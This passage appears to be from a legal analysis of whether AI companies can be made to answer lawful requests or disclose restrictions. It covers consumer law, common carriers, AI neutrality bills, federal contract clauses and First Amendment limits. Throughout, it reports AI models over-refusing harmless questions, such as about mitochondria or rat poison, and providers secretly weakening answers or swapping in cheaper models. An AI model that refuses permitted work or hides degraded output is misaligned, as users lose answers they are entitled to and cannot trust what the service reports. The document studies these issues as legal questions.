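If the company hides a restriction, it may also break European and British bans on misleading omissions, which resemble US deception law. The EU's ban is in Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and Britain's in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) points out that the new direct enforcement powers of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) apply to AI agents' conduct as they do to human conduct. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers not to overstate what AI can do or mislead customers by what the agents leave unsaid. Companies that break the law risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, whereas the FTC usually can't obtain a penalty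 for a first violation of Section 5.

No guidance or case from these authorities in 2025 or 2026 appears to treat an AI refusal as a defect. The CMA's guidance covers businesses that use AI agents to sell products or process refunds. Italy's competition authority opened proceedings in 2025 against DeepSeek and against ScaleUp, the maker of the NOVA AI chatbot. According to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the authority was concerned that consumers received too little or confusing information to make informed choices. The European Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update EU consumer law, but Inside Privacy's *Transparency and Disclosure Obligations for AI Chatbots in Consumer Interactions* identifies the gap as the lack of a general right to reach a human instead of a chatbot.

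The closest official example comes from the Australian Treasury. In it, a shop's chatbot doesn't tell a customer that a rival sells an appliance for less. That omission isn't necessarily misleading. But if the shop lets customers reasonably expect the chatbot to compare prices across all sellers, and it doesn't, the shop may break the law even if it acted in good faith. The chatbot in this example lacks the data rather than declining to use it, and the legal issue is misleading conduct rather than the consumer guarantees. The Treasury concluded that existing law is generally well suited to AI and recommended clearer definitions instead of new AI-specific rights.

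Consumers may also struggle to enforce their rights. In a 2023 Australian survey cited by the Treasury, 31% of consumers who had taken action over a recent problem with a purchase had not yet resolved it. Enforcement can be harder when the provider is foreign. DeepSeek's terms stated that only Chinese law applied, wherever the user lived. Pandit and colleagues consider that clause unfair under EU law, but a subscriber who won in a European court might still have to collect a refund of a few euros from a company in China. The Digital Content Directive partly addresses this by requiring member states to let at least one kind of representative body, such as a public authority or consumer organisation, bring cases to enforce its rules.

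## Whether AI companies could be made to serve every lawful request

A subscriber who learns before paying that an AI service doesn't discuss viruses has little basis for a claim under the laws on deception or defective services. To compel an answer, the subscriber would need a law that requires the company to give one. The closest existing model is the law of common carriers, which requires railways, telephone companies and similar businesses to serve everyone on equal terms.

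### Where the duty to serve comes from

Medieval English law required people in certain trades to serve the whole public. The first reported case, in 1348, concerned a ferryman, according to an Ohio court's history of the doctrine in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026). By the 17th century the duty also covered innkeepers, farriers and carriers of goods. In the United States, Congress applied similar rules to railways in 1887 and to telegraph and telephone companies in 1910 and 1934. An 1860 statute had already required the transcontinental telegraph to send messages "impartially" and in the order it received them, as Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* recounts.

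Courts and scholars disagree about what places a business under this duty. Justice Clarence Thomas reviewed the main answers in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University* (2021). Some scholars think a carrier must have substantial market power. Others think a company need only hold itself out as open to everyone. In 1914 the Supreme Court suggested that a business could also become a matter of "public concern", and it upheld state control of fire insurance rates on that basis. Thomas found this last test "hardly helpful", because most things can be described as being of public interest. He added that governments have sometimes given carriers benefits in return, such as immunity from certain lawsuits or licences that make it harder for rivals to compete.

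AI companies only partly fit these tests. Almost anyone can open a chatbot account, so the companies seem to hold themselves out to the public. But at common law, a carrier had to accept only the kinds of goods it professed to carry, and it could turn away dangerous ones. A company that announces its chatbot won't discuss virology could argue that it never offered that service. It is also doubtful that AI companies receive the government favour, since Section 230 probably gives them little protection for text their own models write.

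### Three different duties

People who call for AI companies to be treated as carriers may mean that a company must accept every customer, treat its customers alike, or produce every lawful output they request. Traditional carriers had only the first two duties. A telephone company must connect a call, but it doesn't have to make the person at the other end answer the caller's question.

| Restriction | Duty it could breach |
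|---|---|
| A company closes the account of a customer who pays and follows its terms | Accepting every customer |
| A company gives a competitor's app slower service than its own | Treating customers alike |
| A vetted laboratory gets an answer that an independent researcher doesn't | Treating customers alike, unless the vetting is a fair reason to distinguish them |
| A filter blocks the same harmless biology question for everyone | Only a duty to produce every lawful output |

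A company could therefore accept every customer, treat them all identically and still refuse harmless requests, such as a request to explain mitochondria. Equal treatment would help users whom a model refuses because of who they are, but it would not prevent most over-refusals.

A related body of law covers public accommodations, which are businesses such as hotels and theatres that are open to the public but are not common carriers. It applies regardless of market power and mainly forbids turning people away for reasons such as race. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), activists sued a Chinese search engine under a New York law of this kind, accusing it of censoring pro-democracy speech. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the court rejected the claim because it conflicted with the search engine's editorial discretion.

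A duty to produce every lawful output would be far broader than either traditional duty. Much of the information that could help someone build a weapon is lawful to publish, so the duty would forbid many safety filters along with the mistaken refusals they cause. It would also make it harder for companies to satisfy the states now suing OpenAI over harmful answers. A telephone company is generally not liable for what callers say to each other. An AI company that had to answer would presumably ask for similar protection, and if that were granted, people harmed by an answer might have nobody to sue.

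A legislature could avoid some of this by exempting dangerous requests. But the company would then have to decide which requests were dangerous before answering them, as its filters do now. The law would need to limit how many mistakes the company could make, and regulators would end up supervising over-refusal rates rather than guaranteeing any particular user an answer.

### The attempt to make digital platforms carriers

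Thomas wrote his opinion three months after Twitter banned Donald Trump. The case was about Trump blocking critics on his account while he was president, and the Court dismissed it as moot because he had left office. Thomas agreed but thought the larger problem was that a few private companies controlled so much speech.

Justice Thomas saw "a fair argument" that some platforms were similar enough to carriers or public accommodations for governments to regulate them that way. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes and criticises this passage in *Deconstructing Justice Thomas’ Pro-Censorship Statement in Knight First Amendment v. Trump*. Thomas thought the argument was strongest for rules that neither stop a company from speaking nor force it to endorse what it carries.

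Justice Thomas also answered the objection that users can go elsewhere. He wrote that what matters is whether the alternatives are comparable, and gave the example of someone who could avoid a toll bridge by swimming the river (quoted in Next TV's *Justice Thomas*). No other justice joined the opinion, and it doesn't bind lower courts. The law professor Eugene Volokh reads Thomas as not arguing that platforms were already carriers under existing law (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms*).

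Florida and Texas soon passed laws based partly on this theory. Florida limited platforms' power to ban political candidates, and Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a First Amendment decision. AEI, a think tank, notes that the majority opinion never mentioned common carriers, although Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering the doctrine.

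In 2021 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a state court to declare Google a common carrier and a public utility (Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Appeals Ruling in Google Common Carrier Case*, 2025). Yost was concerned that Google Search favoured results that made money for Google over the most useful ones. He had no statute to enforce, so he relied on Ohio's common law. In 2022 the trial judge let the suit proceed, the first time a US court had left open the possibility that a big technology company was a common carrier (Washington Examiner's *Ohio court rules Google could be ‘common carrier’ that can be regulated*).

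Yost lost in the trial court in August 2025 and again on appeal on 8 June 2026. Under Ohio law, a business is a common carrier only if it transports people or property and holds itself out as willing to serve everyone indifferently. The appeals court held that Google Search did neither. Search assembles a new page of results for each query, which the judges called "curation and synthesis, not carriage", rather than delivering someone else's property unaltered.

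On the second requirement, the court thought the doctrine fit a free product poorly. Courts applying carrier law have traditionally judged whether a price is reasonable, but Google's users pay nothing, so a duty not to discriminate would have to govern the content and order of the results. Yost also pointed to Google's dominance. The court replied that market power could justify legislation but did not allow judges to skip the two requirements.

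### A model that writes is not much like a wire

In *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, Goldman says, partly in jest, that someone may next claim that AI outputs should be treated like common carriage. On the first requirement, such a suit would be weaker than Ohio's, because a search engine points to pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot usually composes the whole reply. The Ohio court thought Google might conceivably have a duty to accept a query, but the state was complaining about the results, just as a user whose question a model declines is complaining about the response.

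The second requirement may favour the user more than it favoured Ohio. AI companies charge subscribers by the month and developers by the token, so a regulator would have a price to review. For instance, it could ask whether a company should charge for a request that its filter blocked. That question is close to traditional carrier regulation, unlike the question of whether the model should have answered the request.

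Some AI services do resemble carriage. For example, an AI agent might refuse to send an email because of its wording, even though the user wrote it and wants it delivered unaltered. The Ohio court thought that Gmail functioned more like a carrier than Google Search did, although it noted that the Ninth Circuit had questioned whether even Gmail was a carrier. The case for carrier duties is therefore stronger when an agent refuses to send a finished email than when it refuses to write one.

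The blogger vrypan (2026) argues in *LLMs should be common carriers* that AI companies should be treated like telephone companies, which society let profit from their networks but did not let decide who could make lawful calls. In vrypan's view, AI companies should be free to charge what they like and compete on quality, and customers should be free to use the outputs for any lawful purpose, including training other models through distillation.

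This is a reasonable analogy for a developer who buys model access much as a factory buys electricity. But the rule mostly concerns what customers may do with the answers they receive. A company could drop every restriction on the use of its outputs and still refuse some requests. The rule would put more pressure on refusals meant only to prevent distillation, such as Anthropic's block on requests for Claude's full internal reasoning.

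### Why cable television was special

A must-carry rule is a narrower duty. It requires a company to transmit particular speech it would rather leave out, but not to open its whole service to everyone. The main American example is a 1992 statute that required cable operators to carry local broadcast stations. Larger systems had to set aside up to a third of their channels.

In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to apply its strictest constitutional test to the rule requiring cable operators to carry local broadcast stations, and in 1997 it upheld the rule by five votes to four. Several facts about cable helped the government. A cable operator controlled the physical line into the home, so unlike a newspaper, it could cut subscribers off from rivals. About 40% of American households had no cable and relied on free broadcasts, and Congress feared that stations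 would fail if cable operators dropped them. The operator mostly passed on other people's programmes without editing them, and viewers were unlikely to think it agreed with everything it carried.

Chatbots share few of these features. A user can open a rival's chatbot in another browser tab, and the company controls no cable that could block it. The company usually has no existing programme to carry, because the model writes each answer on request. The answer appears under the company's name and in the voice the company gave its product, so readers are more likely to attribute it to the company.

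A must-carry rule would fit better where a chatbot passes on other people's work. A legislature might require an AI search service to include links to local newspapers, or require a chatbot with an app directory to list competitors' apps. These rules would be more like the cable statute, but they would not require a chatbot to answer a question it refuses, such as how a virus enters a cell, though a link might lead the user to an answer.

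Thomas cited a different part of *Turner*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's partial dissent. O'Connor objected that Congress had favoured broadcasters over other programmers, but suggested it might be able to make cable companies act as common carriers for some of their channels. By analogy, a state might regulate only the service through which a company sells model access to other businesses, and leave the company's own chatbot alone.

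### Proposals for equal access to models

The most developed proposals concentrate on that service. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026) starts with a dispute over Windsurf, a startup whose programming tool let customers use Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Within a month, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that the startup would lose much of its direct access to Claude. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never completed the purchase, but some of Windsurf's frustrated customers had already left.

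Anthropic also sells its own programming tool, Claude Code, so it was supplying a competitor. Ramzanali and Rajan's best argument is that this conflict of interest affects far more firms than Windsurf. Thousands of startups build products on a few companies' models, and a supplier that can cut them off, or quietly slow them down, can decide which of them survive. Customers then lose products that might have been better than the supplier's own. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, compare such suppliers to internet providers that blocked or slowed competing voice and video services.

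The sample bill in *AI Neutrality* would outlaw "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers. The ban would cover prices, speed, reliability and access to particular versions of a model. Its main rule comes from the statute that governs telephone companies. Companies could still sell different tiers of service at different prices. They could also refuse customers under the control of a foreign adversary and act against fraud, illegal activity and security incidents.

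The bill does not require companies to produce any particular output. If Anthropic's filter blocked the same biology questions for every developer, including its own staff building Claude products, the bill would not apply. It might apply to a company that gave its own medical app an unfiltered model and sold a filtered one to a competing medical app. The company would then have to show that the two apps were not similarly situated, or that the filter protected against one of the dangers listed in the bill.

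Selective access is harder to classify. Anthropic gives vetted organisations a version of its strongest model that has fewer safeguards. If a small laboratory's security is as good as a large drug company's, the two might count as similarly situated, and the laboratory could then demand the same access. An anonymous developer probably could not, because Anthropic has a sound reason to treat an unknown customer differently.

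The bill could also help ordinary users indirectly by requiring providers to publish their policies on denying service and on the quality of service. If a court read "quality" to include deliberately weaker answers, a hidden restriction like the one on Claude Fable 5 at launch would violate this requirement even without proof that customers had been misled. A developer who learned of the restriction could also decide whether to warn their app's users.

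The main objection to such rules is that AI companies may lack the lasting market power to justify them. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that Anthropic received 40% of spending on developer access in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These shares are large, but OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023, so customers evidently switch providers. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that even a series of temporary leaders can pose substantial risks to developers and users, because small early advantages compound quickly and can lead to lasting control of the market.

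An AI company that leads the market only temporarily can still seriously harm a startup that has five days to replace its main supplier. It has much less power over someone with one unanswered question, who can usually ask another chatbot at once. The case for a duty to serve is therefore stronger for businesses that depend on a model than for the consumers who complain most publicly about refusals.

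Neither proposal is currently law. Ramzanali and Wheeler wrote in May 2026 that Congress and the states could enact neutrality rules. They also wrote that the European Commission had recently decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act to generative AI. That act restricts how the largest platforms treat business customers.

### Carrier status could weaken the FTC

A carrier law could also take away protection that users already have. Section 5 does not apply to "common carriers subject to the Acts to regulate commerce". The FTC Act defines those Acts as essentially the federal statutes on communications and on railways and similar transport, and any laws that amend or supplement them. This exclusion generally does not cover AI companies today, but a federal carrier law could extend it to them.

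The scope of the exclusion was tested in a dispute with parallels to AI. The FTC accused AT&T of selling "unlimited" mobile data and then slowing heavy users' connections without properly telling them. AT&T replied that it was exempt because it also sold ordinary telephone calls, for which it was a common carrier. In 2016 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Decision Provides Critical Win to FTC* explains that both the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, thought this created a gap in which neither agency could police much of what such companies did.

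A larger Ninth Circuit panel reversed that decision in *FTC v. AT&T Mobility, LLC* (2018). It held that the exclusion covers a company only when it acts as a common carrier, so AT&T's telephone business did not exempt its data business.

The same reading would limit the damage from an AI carrier law, but would not prevent it.

| Legal change | Probable effect on the FTC's Section 5 power |
|---|---|
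| A state court declares a chatbot a carrier under state common law | None, because the exclusion depends on federal statutes |
| Congress makes developer access a carrier service under the communications statute | The FTC loses power over that service but keeps it over the company's own chatbot |
| Congress makes consumer chatbots carriers under the communications statute | The FTC loses power over the chatbot service itself |
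| Congress passes a separate neutrality law and preserves the FTC's powers | None |

Under the third option, a subscriber who received secretly weakened answers would need the FCC, or whichever agency enforced the new law, to take up the complaint. That agency might do so vigorously, but a statute written to guarantee access might not ban deception, and the FTC's decades of decisions about misleading claims would not automatically apply. Ramzanali and Rajan mention both the FCC and the FTC but leave the choice of enforcer open. They also note that a full bill could include a savings clause, which preserves existing law. An AI carrier law would need one that named Section 5.

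### When the government is the customer

A set of purchasing terms has come closer to forbidding refusals than any other official text. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy AI models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", and the White House budget office issued guidance in December, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, then drafted a standard contract clause.

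The first version, published in March 2026, went well beyond ideological bias. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let the government use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and required that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, read this as overriding suppliers' safety policies.

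But the draft did not require a supplier to retrain its model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A company might therefore have had to switch off a filter outside the model, but not remove a refusal the model had learned in training. A government biologist would have got past the filter but might still have been refused by the model.

The draft appeared during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. The department had reportedly demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and the government then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

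After industry objected, GSA revised the clause in June to limit the government's licence to each contract's purposes and the model's commercially available features. A supplier could argue that its usual filters are part of its commercial product. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will's (2026) summary in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* mentions no ban on refusals. Suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must acknowledge uncertainty. The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time.

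Suppliers must also report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers worse or less truthful. Ordinary subscribers have no comparable right to notice. The clause overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

These are still conditions set by a buyer. A company can decline the contract, although it may lose a great deal of money, and a private customer can try to negotiate similar terms. A carrier's duty, by contrast, binds the company whether or not it agrees, and anyone who asks for the service can rely on it. If a model refuses a federal employee in breach of a contract, the agency can enforce that contract, but a member of the public who gets the same refusal cannot.

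The March draft would have given the government exclusive use of any model or configuration developed specifically for a federal contract, so a company that built a version with fewer refusals for an agency could not have sold that version to anyone else without permission.

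## Whether the First Amendment bars forced answers and forced disclosures

The draft "must not refuse" clause for federal suppliers' models applied only to companies that chose to sell to the government. If a legislature gave every user the same right, it would be ordering private companies to produce answers they had decided to withhold. The companies would almost certainly challenge that order under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to silence speakers or make them speak. They could raise the same defence against the FTC, or against a customer who asks a judge to penalise a refusal.

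The First Amendment protects a company more as the government's demand comes closer to controlling its model's answers. A company has little protection for a false advertisement, more against a notice it doesn't want to display, and the most against an order to make the model answer. This assumes that a model's output is somebody's speech, which courts have not settled.

### Whose speech an answer is

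A model's answer could be the user's speech, the company's or nobody's. Users have the clearest claim to what they make with a model and then publish. In comments to the FTC, the ACLU (2026) cites federal decisions from California in 2025 and Hawaii in 2026 that protected AI-generated political speech. But a company whose model refuses to write a parody of a governor is in a different position from someone who posts an AI-made one.

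An AI company's claim to be a speaker rests on choices it makes before anyone asks a question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court majority reasoned that social-media platforms express themselves when they decide which posts to include, exclude and prioritise, even though other people wrote the posts. The ACLU sees similar decisions in the Model Spec, where OpenAI instructs ChatGPT to avoid erotica and gore and to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that AI companies exercise judgment when they select training material and check outputs against their policies.

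Two older cases about search engines support this view. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com*, the judge saw "a strong argument" that the First Amendment protects search results from most civil liability and regulation. In *Search King v. Google*, another judge treated a website's ranking as Google's opinion of the site's significance. If choosing and ranking other people's pages is expression, composing a reply seems at least as expressive. But both are trial court decisions, and neither concerned machine-written text.

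Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the five justices behind this part of *Moody*, doubted that every algorithm carries out an editorial choice. In her first example, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them. She thought the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked about a platform that has an AI tool remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine what is hateful.

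In August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, answered part of her question in ruling on a request by Meta, YouTube and TikTok to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. He found that the companies had not yet shown that their feeds were expressive, because relying on an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities" was not an expressive judgment. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it.

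If other courts adopt that distinction, it will help companies defend refusals. A written rule against discussing a subject closely resembles Barrett's first example, while an ordinary answer, which the model writes for one user's request, looks more like the personalised feed. A company could therefore have a stronger claim that it is speaking when its model refuses than when it answers.

That claim would not cover every refusal equally well. Anthropic's staff wrote the rules for Fable 5's biology filter and chose its safety margin, so most of its blocks reflect a human decision. Nobody chose an accidental over-refusal such as the one about rat poison. A secret switch to a cheaper model is even harder to describe as editorial, at least if the company did it to save on computing. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* reads *Moody* as protecting only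 some of what platforms do, and a decision about server costs could well be unprotected.

An AI company can reasonably argue that the First Amendment protects its safety filter even if the filter has no message. Anthropic blocked questions about mitochondria because it feared weapons development, and it had no opinion about mitochondria to express. But in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court did not require a speaker to have a "narrow, succinctly articulable message". A magazine editor who cuts the recipe from an article about explosives is also acting for safety, and few people would deny that this is editing. However, *Moody* was mostly about platforms' choices among viewpoints, and a judge might decline to extend it to safety filters.

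### The view that an answer is what a product does

The best-known ruling against treating output as speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, according to Legal Newsline. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's words were speech "at this stage".

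Her order let the case continue and gave support to people who want courts to treat a chatbot as a product whose design can be defective, though she did not hold that output can never be speech. On that view, a refusal is something the product does, like a car not starting until the seat belt is fastened. A legislature could then require an AI model to perform a function much as it requires a car to have brakes.

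*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free-speech organisation FIRE, argued that Conway had taken too narrow a view of speech and relied too heavily on Barrett's concurrence. It asked for an immediate appeal because early rulings on a new technology tend to have lasting effects. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court will decide the question in this case.

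Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech rather than conduct. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make the related point that books, films and video games are also products. In 2011, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games, even though what appears on the screen depends on the player. A regulator can therefore treat the same object as a product for one purpose and as speech for another. For example, it may set fire-safety standards for game consoles but can't require changes to a game's dialogue.

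This seems the better approach to refusals. If a chatbot fails to load, the service is defective and no one's speech is involved, but if it loads and declines to discuss abortion, the complaint is about what the text leaves out. The ACLU draws a similar line between models that write and models that screen job applicants or steer vehicles. It regards discrimination in hiring or lending as conduct the government may regulate, even when an AI system makes the decision.

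The product argument also poses a risk to people who want to force answers. If output is not speech, a legislature may be able to order a model to explain vaccines, but the next legislature may be able to forbid that explanation. Barthold considers this a reason to prefer treating output as speech.

Cases about harmful output may give courts a clearer answer. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Because the First Amendment does not protect defamation, Google could lose that case even if its AI's output is speech. In another case, the widow of a man killed at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In October she told a federal court that the First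 Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claims, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### What the user's right to receive information adds

The First Amendment also protects people who listen and read. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressees' rights and didn't need to decide whether the foreign publishers had any. The First Amendment could protect a chatbot's output for the same reason, even if a machine has no rights and the company isn't the speaker.

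Conway accepted a version of this argument in *Garcia*. She let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that this is odd because the company is not one of the listeners.

A subscriber who invoked the right to receive information to force a private company's chatbot to answer would fail, as Prager University's First Amendment claim against YouTube did. The Supreme Court also said in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976) that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", and a company that has told its model to decline is unwilling. The right is more useful against a government that tries to increase refusals. If a state banned chatbots from discussing a lawful medical treatment,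 both the company and users who wanted to read about the treatment could challenge the ban.

### Why a law that forces answers would probably fail

If AI output is the company's speech, three Supreme Court cases weigh against a duty to answer. In each case, someone wanted to add to or change what a private speaker produced.

In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that had attacked them. One reason was that printing replies takes up space and costs money. That argument is weak for a chatbot, since answering one user doesn't push out anyone else's answer. But the Court also said the law would fail even if it cost the newspaper nothing, because it intruded on the work of editors. An AI company could rely on that second reason.

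In *Hurley*, Massachusetts courts had used a public accommodations law to make the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade admit a gay, lesbian and bisexual group that wanted to march under its own banner. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because each contingent affects what the whole parade expresses. The organisers could refuse the group even though they had been fairly relaxed about whom they let in. A chatbot company that answers nearly everything could likewise keep the right to leave something out.

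Of the three cases, *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) is the most similar to a chatbot's situation, since it concerned a business that makes expressive work to order. A Colorado web designer did not want to create wedding websites for same-sex couples, and the Court held that the state could not make her. The websites would contain her own words and designs, even though customers would pay for them and supply some of the material. By analogy, a model's essay doesn't stop being expression because a subscriber pays $20 a month.

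303 Creative v. Elenis gives companies less freedom to choose their customers than to choose their messages. The designer in that case said she would work with gay clients on other projects, and the Court treated her objection as one to the message. If a company's model explained tenants' rights to most users but refused people with certain surnames, the company could not easily call that a choice about what to say, because the model gives everyone else the same explanation.

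*Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, strengthens the company's position in two ways. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the ban. The Court sided with her eight to one and told the lower courts to apply a stricter test (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*).

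In the Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, which it considered conduct. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that a government can't turn speech into conduct by renaming it. The same answer would apply to a state that called a chatbot's reply a "product function", provided the reply is speech. *Chiles* doesn't help decide whether it is, since no one doubted that a counsellor talking to a client was speaking.

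Second, Colorado's law favoured one viewpoint. It let counsellors support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one. The Court treats laws that favour one side of a debate as the worst kind of speech regulation and almost never upholds them. Courts would probably strike down a law that required chatbots to answer questions about immigration only in ways the government considered balanced.

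A duty to answer every lawful question is different because it favours no side. Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026) explains that Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately in *Chiles*, distinguishing laws that discriminate by viewpoint from laws that regulate a subject without taking sides. But a neutral duty would still compel speech, so it would probably face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Users have a real interest in getting harmless answers, but a clear notice or a refund would protect much of that interest without dictating any text, so the duty would probably fail strict scrutiny.

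Supporters of forced answers can cite two Supreme Court precedents. In *PruneYard* (1980), the Court let California require a shopping centre to admit people collecting signatures, and in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), it let Congress require universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. In *Moody*, the Court distinguished both cases because the shopping centre and the universities were not producing expression that the visitors would alter. The two precedents might cover an AI agent asked to send a user's finished email, but they do not cover a model asked to write an essay.

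Enforcing a promise is also much easier to defend than imposing a duty. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a source anonymity and then published his name. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from recovering damages under the ordinary law of promises, which applies to everyone. A novelist who paid for a service advertised for every genre could make the same argument to get her money back. Her case would be weaker if she asked a court to order the company to make its model write her murder scenes.

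### Advertising and the content it describes

The government may regulate commercial speech more freely than other expression. The Supreme Court has defined the core of commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, and an advertisement for a chatbot subscription clearly qualifies. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a restriction on truthful commercial speech must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. The FTC can stop a false advertisement without meeting that test because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

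An answer about the French Revolution is not commercial speech, even if the user pays for it, so the protection for false statements in *Alvarez* applies. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal, though no opinion won a majority. The plurality preferred correction by other speakers to punishment by the state.

The same opinion accepted that the government may punish lies told to obtain money or some other benefit. So the First Amendment usually protects a model's wrong answer about history, but it does not protect a company that lies about its model to sell a subscription.

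Critics of the FTC argue that the agency's theory of suppressed accuracy erases this distinction. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, point out that encyclopedias once made bolder promises than AI companies do. The 1922 Encyclopedia Americana promised accuracy and fairness without political or religious prejudice "of any kind". To enforce that promise, the FTC would have had to decide whether the articles were prejudiced.

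Their best example is from 2004, when the activist group MoveOn.org asked the FTC to investigate Fox News for its slogan, "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the Republican chairman at the time, refused, saying there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". Although the slogan advertised a commercial service, proving it false would have required evidence about the content of the news.

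The FTC has sometimes challenged advertisements for books. In *Rodale Press* (1967), it objected to claims that readers of The Health Finder would find the answer to any health problem. The agency said it was judging only the advertising, not the book. The case is a weak precedent because an appeals court set the order aside the following year, holding that the FTC had changed its theory partway through.

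*Agora Financial*, a Maryland case about a book on type 2 diabetes, is more instructive. In 2020 a federal judge declined to assess whether the book's medical claims had scientific support, leaving that for medical professionals to debate. But the judge found that the FTC could challenge two statements in the book's advertising. The advertising said the method had nothing to do with changing the reader's diet, although part of the method dealt only with diet. It also said science had proved the method could reverse diabetes in 28 days, although no one had tested it.

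Szóka and colleagues conclude that the FTC has acted against advertising for media only where a claim was easy to disprove and public health was at stake. The first condition follows from the free-speech problem. The second mainly describes which cases the agency has brought, and the first *Agora* finding does not depend on the subject being diabetes. The judge only had to notice that the book contained a section on diet to see that the advertisement was false. A judge could find just as easily that a service advertised as having no filters on science questions does have one.

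Public Knowledge and its co-signers approve of the FTC's earlier AI cases because each concerned a claim about a product's performance. They object when the agency goes beyond the claim and tries to regulate the product itself. By that reasoning, if a company falsely promised "unfiltered answers," the government could make it drop the word "unfiltered" but could not make it remove the filter.

Many refusal claims pass this test because the deciding evidence is in company records.

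| What the company says | What would prove it false | Whether a court must judge the answers |
|---|---|---|
| "You are using our best model" | Logs showing that another model replied | No |
| "No filters on science questions" | A filter that blocks such questions | Only their subject |
| "We never weaken answers on purpose" | Settings that weaken them | No |
| "The model has no information on this" | A complete answer once the filter is off | Mostly their subject |
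| "Politically neutral" | Answers that lean to one side | Yes |
| "The best possible answer" | A better answer | Yes |

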